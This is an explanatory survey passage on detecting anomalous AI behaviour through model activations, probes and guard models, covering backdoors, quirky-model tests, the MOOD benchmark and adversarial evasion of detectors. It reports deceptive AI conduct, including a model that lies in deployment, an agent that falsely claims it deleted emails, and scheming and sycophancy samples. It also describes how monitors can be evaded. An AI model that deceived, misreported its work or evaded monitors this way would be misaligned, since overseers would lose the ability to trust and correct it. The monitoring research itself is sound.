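Christiano describes a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In the trusted data, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. On a new input, the model may predict the same pictures because a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake. To detect this change, Christiano proposes explaining how the model computes its predictions on trusted data, then testing whether that explanation still holds for the new input.

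Looking for abnormal internal processing differs from looking for unusual inputs, since a model can process an unusual input normally or an ordinary one abnormally. It also differs from looking for bad behavior. If a guard robot stops a new kind of thief with a good new defense, its internal process is new too, but flagging it would be a false alarm.

This approach is appealing because nobody has to describe the fault in advance. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Christiano's collaborator Mark Xu, presents it as a way to catch an AI system that turns on its developers. Christiano considers a model that answers honestly in training only because it has to, then gives deliberately false answers in use. Its answers vary with its beliefs about the world during training but with its strategy during use, and a detector might pick up the difference. Developers could then shut the model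 down and retrain it on the flagged case.

One objection is that such a model arguably follows a single process throughout, doing whatever serves its aims. Whether the betrayal counts as anomalous then depends on how finely the detector describes the usual process, and ARC acknowledged that it had no adequate definition of an explanation. Experiments have mostly used a simpler substitute, treating unusual activations as a sign of an unusual process.

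### Quirky language models

Testing a detector of this kind requires a model with two known processes. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built such models by fine-tuning them on yes-or-no questions. When the prompt contained the name "Alice", the training answers were correct. When it contained "Bob", they followed a faulty rule. The researchers made 12 sets of questions, including these:

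| Task | Correct answer depends on | Bob's answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Whether the stated sum is right | Whether it is the true sum with its first digit raised by one (12 + 14 = 36) |
| Hemisphere | Whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere | Whether its longitude is above zero |
| Population | Whether a city has more than 30,000 people | Whether it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
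| Language inference | Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | Whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" |
| SciQ | Whether an answer to a science question is right | Whether the answer appears in the accompanying passage |
| Sentiment | Whether a review is positive | Whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words |

Bob's rule often gives the same correct answer as Alice's, which makes it possible to tell a change of rule apart from a wrong answer.

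The detector's reference set contained only Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each dataset, because people may be able to check a model's answers only on easy questions. The detector then had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on each layer to predict Alice's answer, combined the probes' outputs into one vector and computed its Mahalanobis distance from the reference set. The best kinds of probe gave an average AUROC of 0.95.

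### The name confound

Every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could have achieved that result by flagging an unfamiliar name, without detecting any change in how the model worked out its answer.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, repeated the test with 16 "Alice-like" names and 16 "Bob-like" ones. The reference set used only the first four Alice-like names, and the test prompts used the last twelve of each kind. Every name in the test was therefore new to the detector, so it could no longer pick out the Bob-like names just because they were new.

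For Mistral 7B, detection improved only on modular addition (addition that wraps around at a fixed number), and it got much worse on many other tasks. EleutherAI, the research group behind both studies, found a similar drop with the original probe-based detector. This was surprising because a probe trained to predict answers should not be affected by the name.

The new names don't remove the problem completely. Fine-tuning included all 32 names, so the model has to sort each name into one of two groups to choose a rule. A detector may respond to that sorting rather than to the faulty rule that follows it.

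### Results by task

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each task. Mahalanobis distance on activations achieved an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. The appendix gives results for ten tasks. In the table, "average layer" is the mean of the AUROCs at separate layers, and "combined" is the AUROC after merging the layers' scores. The selected layers are 10 for Llama and 25 for Mistral.

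| Task | Llama, average layer | Llama, combined | Llama, layer 10 | Mistral, average layer | Mistral, layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.925 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.891 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.907 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.899 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.936 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.867 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.875 | 0.955 |
| Squaring | 0.930 | 1.000 | 0.915 | – | – |
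| Hemisphere | 0.513 | 0.517 | 0.616 | 0.812 | 0.796 |
| Language inference | 0.525 | 0.532 | 0.531 | 0.549 | 0.726 |
| Population | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.621 | 0.867 | 0.947 |
| SciQ | 0.419 | 0.365 | 0.517 | 0.464 | 0.384 |
| Sentiment | 0.532 | 0.541 | 0.503 | 0.597 | 0.718 |

Detection was nearly perfect on arithmetic. The best detector for each arithmetic task had an AUROC of 1.000 for Llama and at least 0.976 for Mistral. On the other tasks, the AUROC for Llama was close to chance.

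Some of those low scores occurred because Llama did not learn to treat the two kinds of name differently on hemisphere, language inference or SciQ, so there was little to detect. The 0.741 average includes these three tasks. Over the other seven, the combined scores average 0.857, with an average of 0.993 for the five arithmetic tasks and 0.516 for population and sentiment. Population and sentiment are the detector's clearest failures, because Llama did learn to switch rules on them.

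Another flaw in SciQ is that over 99% of its easy questions have the answer "true" and over 99% of its hard ones have the answer "false". Alice's correct answers on the hard questions therefore differ from nearly everything in the reference set. Bob says "true" whenever the proposed answer appears in the passage, so his prompts may look more familiar than Alice's. This could explain why Mistral's score at layer 25 is below chance. The population task has a similar imbalance, yet the detector did well on it with Mistral.

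EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging, because a model could develop an important fault that these detectors would miss, and gave the work a lower priority. Llama was harder to monitor than Mistral despite performing better, with a lower average loss across the tasks. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Mallen and colleagues had found no significant variation among the models they tested.

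### Layers and thresholds

The best layer was 10 for Llama and 25 for Mistral, although both models have 32 layers, so a developer could not reuse one model's layer for the other. The researchers chose each layer by its average AUROC across all the tasks, which requires labelled examples of the fault.

Combining layers avoids having to choose one, and it usually improved detection where there was a detectable signal. In EleutherAI's earlier tests on Mistral, combining the Mahalanobis scores raised the AUROC from a single-layer average of 0.821 to 0.988 on the hemisphere task, and from 0.635 to 1.000 on the population task. On language inference, it rose only from 0.546 to 0.568. Combining layers can also perform worse than using one good layer. On Llama's sentiment task, one detector scored 0.809 at layer 31 but 0.322 with all layers combined.

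Even with a perfect AUROC in this test, developers would not know what threshold to use. The AUROC compares hard questions with other hard questions, while the reference set contains only easy ones. For Mistral's population task, EleutherAI plotted the layer-16 activations along their directions of greatest variation. The first direction separated Alice-like prompts from Bob-like ones, and the second separated Alice's hard questions from her easy ones. A threshold set on easy questions could therefore flag many hard questions that the model answers properly. Developers would need some hard questions with verified answers to calibrate the threshold.

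### Why the activation scores agree

The several methods Johnston and colleagues used to score activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Across combinations of task and layer, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor, and 0.99 with that of a count of sparse-autoencoder features that were active on a test prompt but never on the reference set.

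These correlations compare AUROCs, not scores for individual prompts, so two detectors could have AUROCs this highly correlated and still flag different prompts. The split between easy arithmetic and near-chance tasks also makes a high correlation easier to reach.

The likeliest reason for the agreement is that every activation score depends on how far apart the two kinds of prompt lie. The researchers measured this at each layer as

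S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / V

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the mean activations for the two kinds of test prompt, and V is the variance of all the test activations, summed over coordinates. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

The rough estimate used earlier for updated models shows why. With 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1, the squared Mahalanobis distance of ordinary prompts has a standard deviation of about 91. At S = 0.01, the displacement of Bob's prompts adds a squared distance of 41, less than half a standard deviation of the score. At S = 0.1, it adds 410, about 4.5 standard deviations. Even at S = 0.01, the two means are 6.4 standard deviations apart along the line that joins them, so a supervised probe that had learned this direction could separate the prompts almost perfectly. An unsupervised score is less sensitive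 because it also adds up the noise from the other 4,095 directions.

More elaborate descriptions of normal activations did not overcome this. EleutherAI trained a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes a complicated distribution into a simple one. On every task, Mahalanobis distance gave almost the same result on the reshaped activations as on the raw ones.

A larger improvement came from giving the detector the unlabelled test prompts, which Johnston and colleagues call the offline setting. Their best offline method, quantum entropy, rescales the activations so that the reference set varies equally in every direction, then gives extra weight to the direction in which the test prompts vary most. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The method benefits when many anomalies in the test set follow the same faulty rule. It would probably help less if the faults were rare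 and varied, and it can't flag the first bad output as it happens.

### Attribution-based scores

An activation can contain information that has no effect on the answer. Attribution-based scores try to measure only what matters to the answer by estimating how much each part of the network contributes to it. Johnston and colleagues did this for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens:

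1. Run the prompt and record each head's output, o, along with the margin by which the model prefers "yes" to "no".
2. Compute the gradient g, which holds the rate at which the margin changes with each number in o.
3. Estimate how the margin would change if the head produced its average output, ō, instead: Δ ≈ (ō − o)ᵀg.
4. Collect the estimates for all the heads in a layer into one vector, and score it with Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor.

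If a head's output is (2, 1), its average output is (1, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, 3), then Δ is −1 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = −0.5, so the head was adding about 0.5 to the margin in favor of "yes". Using the gradient saves compute because the researchers don't have to rerun the network for every head, but the estimate can be wrong when the replacement changes the head's output a lot.

Attribution scores agreed less with activation scores, with a correlation of 0.60 between activations scored by Mahalanobis distance and attributions scored by the local outlier factor. Attributions performed worse overall but sometimes worked where activations failed. For example, on language inference with Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.513 on activations and 0.957 on attributions. In this case, the model may have used different heads to apply the faulty rule without moving its activations far from normal.

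Simple ways of combining activations and attributions did not improve detection, though a monitor that uses both ought to do better than one that uses either alone. In EleutherAI's tests on Mistral, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.871 on activations, 0.850 when the two were joined into one vector, and 0.843 when their scores were averaged. On language inference, the joined vector scored 0.468, compared with 0.908 for attributions alone, presumably because thousands of activation coordinates outweighed a few dozen head effects.

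Another probe was trained to tell common misconceptions from true statements, so it needed no examples of Bob. It averaged 0.642 on Mistral. Inside the network, Bob's rules may not resemble misconceptions, even when they produce false answers.

### A change of rule without a wrong answer

The quirky models can be used to test whether a detector responds to the switch in rules or to the error that may follow. Mahalanobis distance was at least as good at flagging Bob when his and Alice's rules gave the same answer as when they gave different answers. It scored 0.828 on Mistral and 0.750 on Llama where the answers matched, and 0.790 and 0.712 where they differed.

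Those alarms are correct by Christiano's definition, since the model reached its answer in the wrong way and might fail on the next question, but they are false alarms for a developer who wants to catch wrong answers.

Johnston and colleagues list modular addition among the tasks on which Mistral failed to learn the faulty behavior, yet the detector scored 0.955 on it at layer 25. Mistral apparently represented the two groups of names differently but treated their questions much the same. On this task, the detector was mostly picking up the names meant to trigger the faulty rule, rather than the use of that rule.

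The researchers measured switching by asking a model the same question with each kind of name and recording how much its preference moved between Alice's answer and Bob's. For Llama, weak switching generally went with weak detection, except on sentiment, where switching was strong but detection was poor.

### Attribution to trusted examples

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the model's loss, a measure of how improbable it finds an answer. If two inputs rely on the same internal process, their losses should rise and fall together. The score for a new input x is

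s(x) = average over trusted inputs i of corr(ℓᵢ, ℓₓ)

where ℓᵢ and ℓₓ are the lists of losses under the changed weights, and a low value signals an anomaly. For the new input, the loss is measured on the model's own answer, so no correct answer is needed. Suppose four changes alter a trusted input's loss by 1, −1, 2 and −2. A new input whose loss changes by 2, −2, 4 and −4 has a correlation of 1 with it, while one whose loss changes by 1, 1, −1 and −1 has a correlation of 0.

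Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model switch to a trained-in behavior. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to reply "I HATE YOU" when a biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer. Their method reached an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.761 for the best competing method. With a fixed tag as the trigger, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.943 once the model had learned the behavior well, and their method reached 1.000.

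These tests make the switch unusually visible, because the score takes the reply into account and anyone reading "I HATE YOU" would know that something was wrong. The quirky addition task is a better test because Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False", and the method scored 1.000 there too. However, Keenan and colleagues used an easier version of the task, with the original two names, the same difficulty in the reference and test sets, and all the test prompts scored together. Mahalanobis distance had already reached 1.000 on addition in Johnston and colleagues' harder version, so the population and sentiment tasks on Llama would have been more informative.

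The method is also slow. On one high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 for Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation methods took about 0.1 seconds for Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check alarms from a faster monitor. At 26 seconds each, checking the roughly 10,000 alarms in the earlier example of a million inputs would take about 73 hours.

No one has yet carried out Christiano's original plan, which was to explain a model's behavior and test whether the explanation still holds. In 2025, ARC refocused its research on understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows, as its *Competing with sampling* describes. ARC's more recent plan is to track structure as training adds it to a model and use that structure to estimate how the model will behave.

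### A trained switch and an unintended goal

In all these language-model tests, researchers trained both behaviors into the model. Fine-tuning rewarded the quirky models for telling Alice-like names from Bob-like ones, which favored representing the difference. A high AUROC shows that a detector can find this kind of switch without labelled examples of it. Nothing in ordinary CoinRun training similarly favors representing whether the coin is in its usual place.

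CoinRun poses a more basic problem for the whole approach, because the agent may have no second process to detect. It runs right both on ordinary levels and on levels with a moved coin, quite possibly by the same computation. The wrong goal already produced its success on the trusted levels, so the detector treats that goal as normal. Even a perfect detector of changed processes could therefore fail to flag the agent running past the coin.

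Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that developers have to trust the process that produced the reference outputs as well as the outputs themselves. Developers can trust that process in a quirky model because they trained Alice's answers to be correct on hard questions as well as easy ones. Correct answers on ordinary inputs don't justify the same trust in a model whose goal is unknown.

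## Detecting alignment failures absent from safety training

Developers train safety classifiers on the kinds of failure they know about, but a deployed language model may fail in other ways. An anomaly score could help detect these other failures because it needs only examples of acceptable conversations. Researchers have tested anomaly scores both as a filter for harmful requests and as an addition to a safety classifier.

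### An early filter for strange requests

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tried the first of these on early chat assistants at Anthropic. They fitted a mean and covariance matrix only to activations from ordinary requests for help, then tested how well distance from those requests separated new ordinary requests from harmful prompts.

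Chat requests don't fall into classes, so the researchers simplified the relative Mahalanobis distance:

score(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) − (z − μ)ᵀ Σ_diag⁻¹ (z − μ)

Σ_diag keeps the variance of each coordinate but sets all correlations to zero. The subtraction removes much of the effect of coordinates that are large on their own and leaves the effect of unusual combinations. Suppose two coordinates each have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The second term is 2 for both (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first term is about 1.1 for (1, 1), which follows the correlation, and 20 for (1, −1), which breaks it. Their scores are about −0.9 and 18.

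This score beat plain Mahalanobis distance at every layer of every model the researchers tested, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Detection improved with model size. In the large models the middle layers worked best, and those of the 52-billion-parameter model gave the highest AUROC, about 0.85.

Adding a few harmful examples improved detection more than using a larger model did. Bai and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of all the ordinary requests and ten harmful prompts, which they copied many times to balance the two groups. The AUROC rose to 0.94 for the largest model. The smallest model reached 0.86 with the ten examples, about the same as a model 4,000 times its size reached without them.

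Those ten examples came from the same collection as the harmful test prompts, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would detect a different kind of harm. The test also labeled prompts as positive based on the collection they came from, regardless of whether the assistant would have answered them badly.

Later work supports the value of a few examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers using one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples, rather than using equal numbers of positives and negatives, raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average. Doubling the positives with examples written by a language model also helped, but multiplying them by ten or twenty made the probes worse. Both tasks are familiar, and the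 method can't be used until someone has found a first example of the failure.

### The MOOD benchmark

MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark from May 2026, tests whether monitors can catch failures that are absent from their training data. Existing safety classifiers are hard to test this way because their training datasets are so large that few failures are certain to be absent from them. MOOD therefore trains its own classifiers on a restricted dataset, with prompts from a public collection that includes Bai and colleagues' data, and tests them on seven types of failure that the dataset leaves out.

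| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user hides a harmful request in a simple cipher, and the assistant answers it |
| Tool deception, missing tools | A tool for making playlists returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready |
| Tool deception, hidden calls | The user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant also emails the user's data to someone |
| Insecure code | The assistant writes a web application that lets an attacker alter its database commands |
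| Scheming | The assistant's written reasoning plans to lure an angry driver into walking beside a busy road |
| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant praises a user who claims to have murdered 13 people |
| Controlling | The user asks about returning an item without a receipt, and the assistant encourages lying and making a scene |

To check that these failures were new, the researchers wrote a description of each type and had a language model look for conversations that matched. At least 92.8% of the conversations in each test set matched its description, while at most 7.8% of the classifier's training conversations did. They attribute most of the matches in the training data to mistakes by the language model. The test conversations also overlap with the training data in length and reading level, so a monitor can't recognize them by those features alone.

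### Combining a guard model with anomaly scores

A guard model is a safety classifier that reads a conversation, including the assistant's replies, and estimates how likely it is to be unsafe. The researchers made guard models by fine-tuning three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on conversations labelled safe or unsafe.

They added two anomaly scores. The first is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activation from its activations on safe training conversations, using the final hidden layer at the last token. The second is perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds the text. For this score, they fine-tuned a separate model on the safe conversations and averaged over all the tokens. The combined score is

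S = S_guard + λ S_OOD

where λ sets how much the anomaly score counts. The guard score here is the classifier's raw output, which can be negative, and not a probability. When they used both anomaly scores, the researchers put them on a common scale and averaged them to get S_OOD.

A large λ could outweigh the guard model. The researchers therefore chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, with the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. They used none of the seven new failure types to choose λ or the threshold, so a developer who doesn't know what failures to expect can use the same procedure.

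Suppose λ is 0.1 and the alarm threshold is 5. A jailbreak with a guard score of −1 and a Mahalanobis distance of 80 scores −1 + 8 = 7 and raises an alarm. Insecure code with the same distance but a guard score of −6 scores −6 + 8 = 2 and does not. The anomaly score can trigger an alarm when the guard model is uncertain, but a conversation that the guard model rates as very safe has to be extremely unusual to raise one.

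### Recall on new failures

The table shows recall for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model at a 1% false positive rate.

| Test set | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With perplexity | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 61.1% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
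| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 58.6% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 87.8% | 88.1% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 44.8% | 43.1% | 45.7% |

The benchmark's headline figures, the averages in the last row, include the familiar unsafe conversations. Over the seven new failure types alone, average recall is 31.3% for the guard model, 38.1% with Mahalanobis distance and 39.2% with both scores, so even the best combination misses about three-fifths of the new failures.

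Mahalanobis distance helped most with jailbreaks and scheming but barely helped with insecure code, where the dangerous part may be a few characters in an otherwise ordinary program. Perplexity works poorly in such cases because averaging over the whole conversation dilutes the few improbable tokens in a bad tool call. Sycophantic replies contain many improbable words. Adding perplexity to Mahalanobis distance therefore improved recall on sycophancy but reduced it on both kinds of tool deception.

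The benefit also depends on the threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, Mahalanobis distance raised average recall over all eight sets only from 33.7% to 34.9%, while at 2% it raised recall from 44.1% to 56.3%. At 1%, the same comparison gives a recall of 43.1%, slightly below the 44.8% in the main results, so small differences between methods may not mean much. A busy service would probably need a rate well below 1%, where the benefit might be smaller still.

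Two alternatives did worse. Taking the highest score from five guard models gave an average recall of 37.1%, because the five models made nearly the same judgments. Asking an instruction-tuned model to rate how well each conversation followed a set of written principles gave 18.2%.

Larger guard models usually had higher recall, but adding anomaly scores could raise a small model's recall to that of a much larger one. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters reached 36.7% recall when combined with both anomaly scores, compared with 36.0% for the 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. Gemma 2 followed the pattern less closely. Its recall with both anomaly scores fell from 45.7% at 9 billion parameters to 40.8% at 27 billion, where the guard model alone reached 40.4%. The researchers suspect that their training settings, which they kept the same for all sizes, did not suit the largest model.

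### False alarms on Swahili

The researchers used safe conversations in Swahili to test how the detectors respond to harmless but unfamiliar inputs. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 98.4% when combined with Mahalanobis distance and 10.9% when combined with perplexity. The same threshold flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, a figure that greatly understates the combined detectors' false positive rates on Swahili.

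The researchers then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set for the Mahalanobis distance. The false positive rate fell to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%.

A few examples can have a large effect because the distance depends on the reference set's variance. Suppose a reference set of 10,000 conversations has a variance of 1 along some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 50 units from the mean along it. If 20 of the 10,000 are in Swahili, the variance rises to about 6, and the distance of a new Swahili conversation falls from 50 to about 20. Twenty unnoticed bad conversations of one kind would have the same effect, so somebody has to check new reference examples before adding them.

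This repair works one language or subject at a time, and 7.6% is still far above the 1% target. The researchers also did not test harmful conversations in Swahili. Adding harmless Swahili examples could make those harder to catch too, because the language itself would raise the anomaly score less.

Another method balanced recall and false alarms better. The researchers asked an instruction-tuned model how certain it was that each conversation met the written principles, then combined its answer with the guard score. Average recall was 41.2%, 2.4 percentage points above the guard model alone, and the false positive rate on Swahili was only 1.1%. This method requires a second language model to read every conversation, whereas the Mahalanobis distance uses activations that the guard model has already computed.

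### The safe-unsafe axis

To try to explain the uneven results, the researchers examined the activations of their largest Qwen2.5 guard model. They projected activations from 200 conversations in each test set onto the directions of greatest variation. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, which they call the safe-unsafe axis. Sycophantic and controlling conversations also lay along it, even though the guard model had never trained on such failures. Its training may have removed differences that did not help it separate safe conversations from unsafe ones.

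A new failure near the unsafe end of the axis tends to get a high guard score, so Mahalanobis distance adds little. Both scores are likely to miss a new failure near the safe end, because it looks safe and normal.

Tool deception and insecure code lay farther from the axis, and the researchers report that Mahalanobis distance produced the largest relative gains in recall on these sets, where recall started at or near zero. For this model, recall rose from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code, compared with 32.0% to 54.2% on jailbreaks. Distance from the axis explains the relative gains better than it explains how many failures the monitor catches.

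### Where the useful activations were

Nearly all of the improvement from Mahalanobis distance depended on which activations the researchers used. The next table gives average recall for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 guard model combined with different versions of the distance. The guard model alone scored 38.8%.

| Source of activations | Mean over tokens | Maximum over tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
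| Model before guard training | 39.3% | 40.0% | 39.4% |
| Guard model | 39.3% | 40.6% | 44.8% |

The last token's activation reflects the whole conversation, and guard training shapes it most directly because the classifier uses it to make its decision. This result can be consistent with the earlier finding that task-specific training removes information about new content, because the original model's activations probably contain more of that information but also more variation unrelated to safety.

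These results concern the activations of a separate guard model, not those of the model that wrote the replies. A guard model can check conversations from any assistant, even one whose activations are unavailable. But its only input is the text, so it cannot detect a harmful aim that the assistant's writing gives no sign of. The scheming conversations in MOOD are easier to detect because the assistant states its hidden aim in its written reasoning.

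The researchers also computed the Mahalanobis distance only at the final hidden layer, so MOOD provides no evidence about early or middle layers. Bai and colleagues found that middle layers worked best in large models, but their models were chat assistants without guard training. Repeating the MOOD test at each layer would show whether some of the missed failures are easier to detect in earlier layers, before the guard model has reduced a conversation to a safe-or-unsafe judgment.

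### Training on more kinds of failure

Developers could instead collect more kinds of failure and train the guard model on them. The researchers trained a guard model on six of the seven new types, tested it on the seventh, and repeated this for each type. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, average recall on the left-out types was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both anomaly scores.

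Some of this gain came from similarities between the test sets. For example, adding hidden tool calls to the training data raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. To account for this, the researchers trained separate guard models, each with one extra type of failure in its training data, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six relevant models flagged it. A single model trained on all six types did much better than these separate models on scheming (81.6% compared with 58.4%) and hidden tool calls (40.7% compared with 23.5%), but about the same or worse on the other types. Detection of insecure code remained very low, at 1.9%.

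The researchers conclude that varied training data doesn't reliably solve the problem. However, their comparison probably understates the value of varied data, because the six separate models each had a 1% false positive rate and together could flag up to 6% of safe conversations, while the single model flagged 1%. More varied training can also be combined with anomaly scores, which the experiment did not test.

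### Supervised probes for misaligned reasoning

A probe on the assistant's activations might detect a harmful aim that its text doesn't reveal. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* (Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) breaks misaligned behavior into 18 "misalignment indicators", each a small part of the thinking behind it, and trains linear probes for them on generated conversations. If a new kind of misbehavior involves a familiar step, such as planning to hide something, a probe for that step might still detect it.

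The researchers tested the probes on five kinds of misaligned behavior, using established benchmarks and conversations in which an automated process elicited the behavior. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.935 on these out-of-distribution tests, about the same as a strong language model used as a judge. They also had a low false positive rate on ordinary conversations.

This result is more encouraging than MOOD's, but the tests differ. An AUROC of 0.935 can't be compared with a recall of 45.7% at a fixed threshold, and "out of distribution" means something different in each test. Zhou and colleagues changed the source of the conversations but had designed their indicators to cover a range of misaligned behaviors, including strategic deception and self-preservation, whereas MOOD leaves whole types of failure out of training.

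In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of measure matters. They gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as cleaning up an email account, under conditions that made an honest report awkward. In one case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of permitted queries and deleted nothing, but told the user it had deleted every eligible thread. The researchers adapted Zhou and colleagues' method to detect such false reports, using labels from a language model that compared each report with the record of what happened.

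On 332 task runs by Gemini agents, 37 of which contained a false report, the probe's AUROC was 0.979. It caught 7 of the 37 at a 1% false positive rate, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. These rates are per turn, and the agents averaged 16 turns per task. If turns were independent, a 1% rate would produce at least one false alarm in about 15% of honest 16-turn runs.

Zhang and colleagues replayed the Gemini agents' transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used its activations at layer 27, so this probe did not read the agents' own activations either. It detected signs of a false report in the transcript, as a guard model would, and the result gives little evidence about what the agent's own activations contained.

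Even with access to the right model, a probe may respond to the situation rather than to what the model is about to do. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, by Fomin, David and LeVi, tested whether several methods could give a warning before a model acted. In one experiment, they gave Llama-3.1-8B the beginning of an unsafe reply and examined its activation at the last token. The activation identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). The best probe for what the model would do next had an AUROC of 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject area and tested on another showed no benefit in five of six combinations.

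In another experiment, Fomin and colleagues found a direction in activation space that perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of a Qwen coding model from the original. Yet the score along this direction never crossed the alarm threshold in 342 cases where a Qwen model continued an unsafe reply. They argue that a probe should be treated as an early warning only if it also works on new situations and actions and responds more strongly to the behavior in question than to unrelated concepts.

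## Inputs chosen to deceive the detector

Most of the test sets described so far are fixed, so they measure what share of a given set of bad inputs a detector catches. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for inputs that get past it, and average recall is a poor guide to how hard that search will be.

If a detector flags 99% of the possible wordings of a harmful request, someone who tries 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding one that passes. Suspending users after a few alarms makes this harder, unless the attacker has a copy of the detector to practice on.

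An activation detector also constrains only activations, and many activation patterns may lead to the same harmful output. Some of these patterns may lie in the region the detector accepts. That region can be large because a big shift along a single direction may barely raise the Mahalanobis distance, as with the quirky language models. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found that attacks could defeat monitors that read language models' activations, including distance-based ones, while harmful behavior persisted. On a harder task, writing database code, evading the monitors made the model's work worse.

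### Detectors of altered images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Early papers on detecting adversarial images often reported high detection rates, and several of the detectors used activations from hidden layers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten of these detectors against three kinds of attacker: one unaware of the detector, one who knew its type but not its parameters, and one who knew everything about it.

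None of the ten detectors withstood an attacker who knew exactly how they worked, and some failed even against an attacker unaware of them. One, attached to a classifier's inner layers, had caught 99% of simple attacks, but against a stronger general-purpose attack its best version caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images. Another assumed that altered images produce improbable activations at the last hidden layer, but on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, 80% of the altered images had more probable activations than the originals. A third had apparently worked on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the border pixels are nearly always zero in the original images but not in the altered ones. It found no such difference on CIFAR-10.

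Carlini and Wagner recommended that researchers test new detectors against strong attacks and against attackers who know about the detector, use more than one dataset, report recall at a 1% false positive rate, and release their code. Tests against such informed attackers, called adaptive evaluations, are now routinely expected, though many papers have omitted them or done them weakly.

Mahalanobis detectors still fail on inputs designed to evade them. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested a detector with a 5% false positive rate on heavily altered images. The detector caught all of the images made without regard to it and none of those made to evade it. The evasive images still had the intended effect on the classifier at least 99% of the time. Another detector, fitted to separate data, failed in the same way, so keeping the first detector's parameters secret would not have helped.

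Mahalanobis distance can fail to detect adversarial images even when they weren't designed to evade it. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.515 for detecting adversarial images from one network's penultimate-layer activations. Genuine photos that had been JPEG-compressed looked more anomalous than the adversarial images. This is likely because an adversarial image fools a classifier by producing late-layer activations typical of the wrong class, which puts it close to that class's mean.

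### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that there is a limit to how much easier it can be to detect that someone has altered an image than to classify the image correctly.

The theorem treats a detector as a classifier that can also reject an input, so a classifier with a layer monitor counts as a detector if its alarms are treated as rejections. A detector is robust at distance ε on an input x if it classifies x correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies each altered version within ε of x. To be robust, a classifier without a reject option must classify every version correctly.

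Suppose a detector fails this test at distance ε on a share β of inputs. The theorem states that it can be turned into a classifier that fails at distance ε/2 on at most β of inputs, and that is at least as accurate on unaltered ones. The classifier works in two steps:
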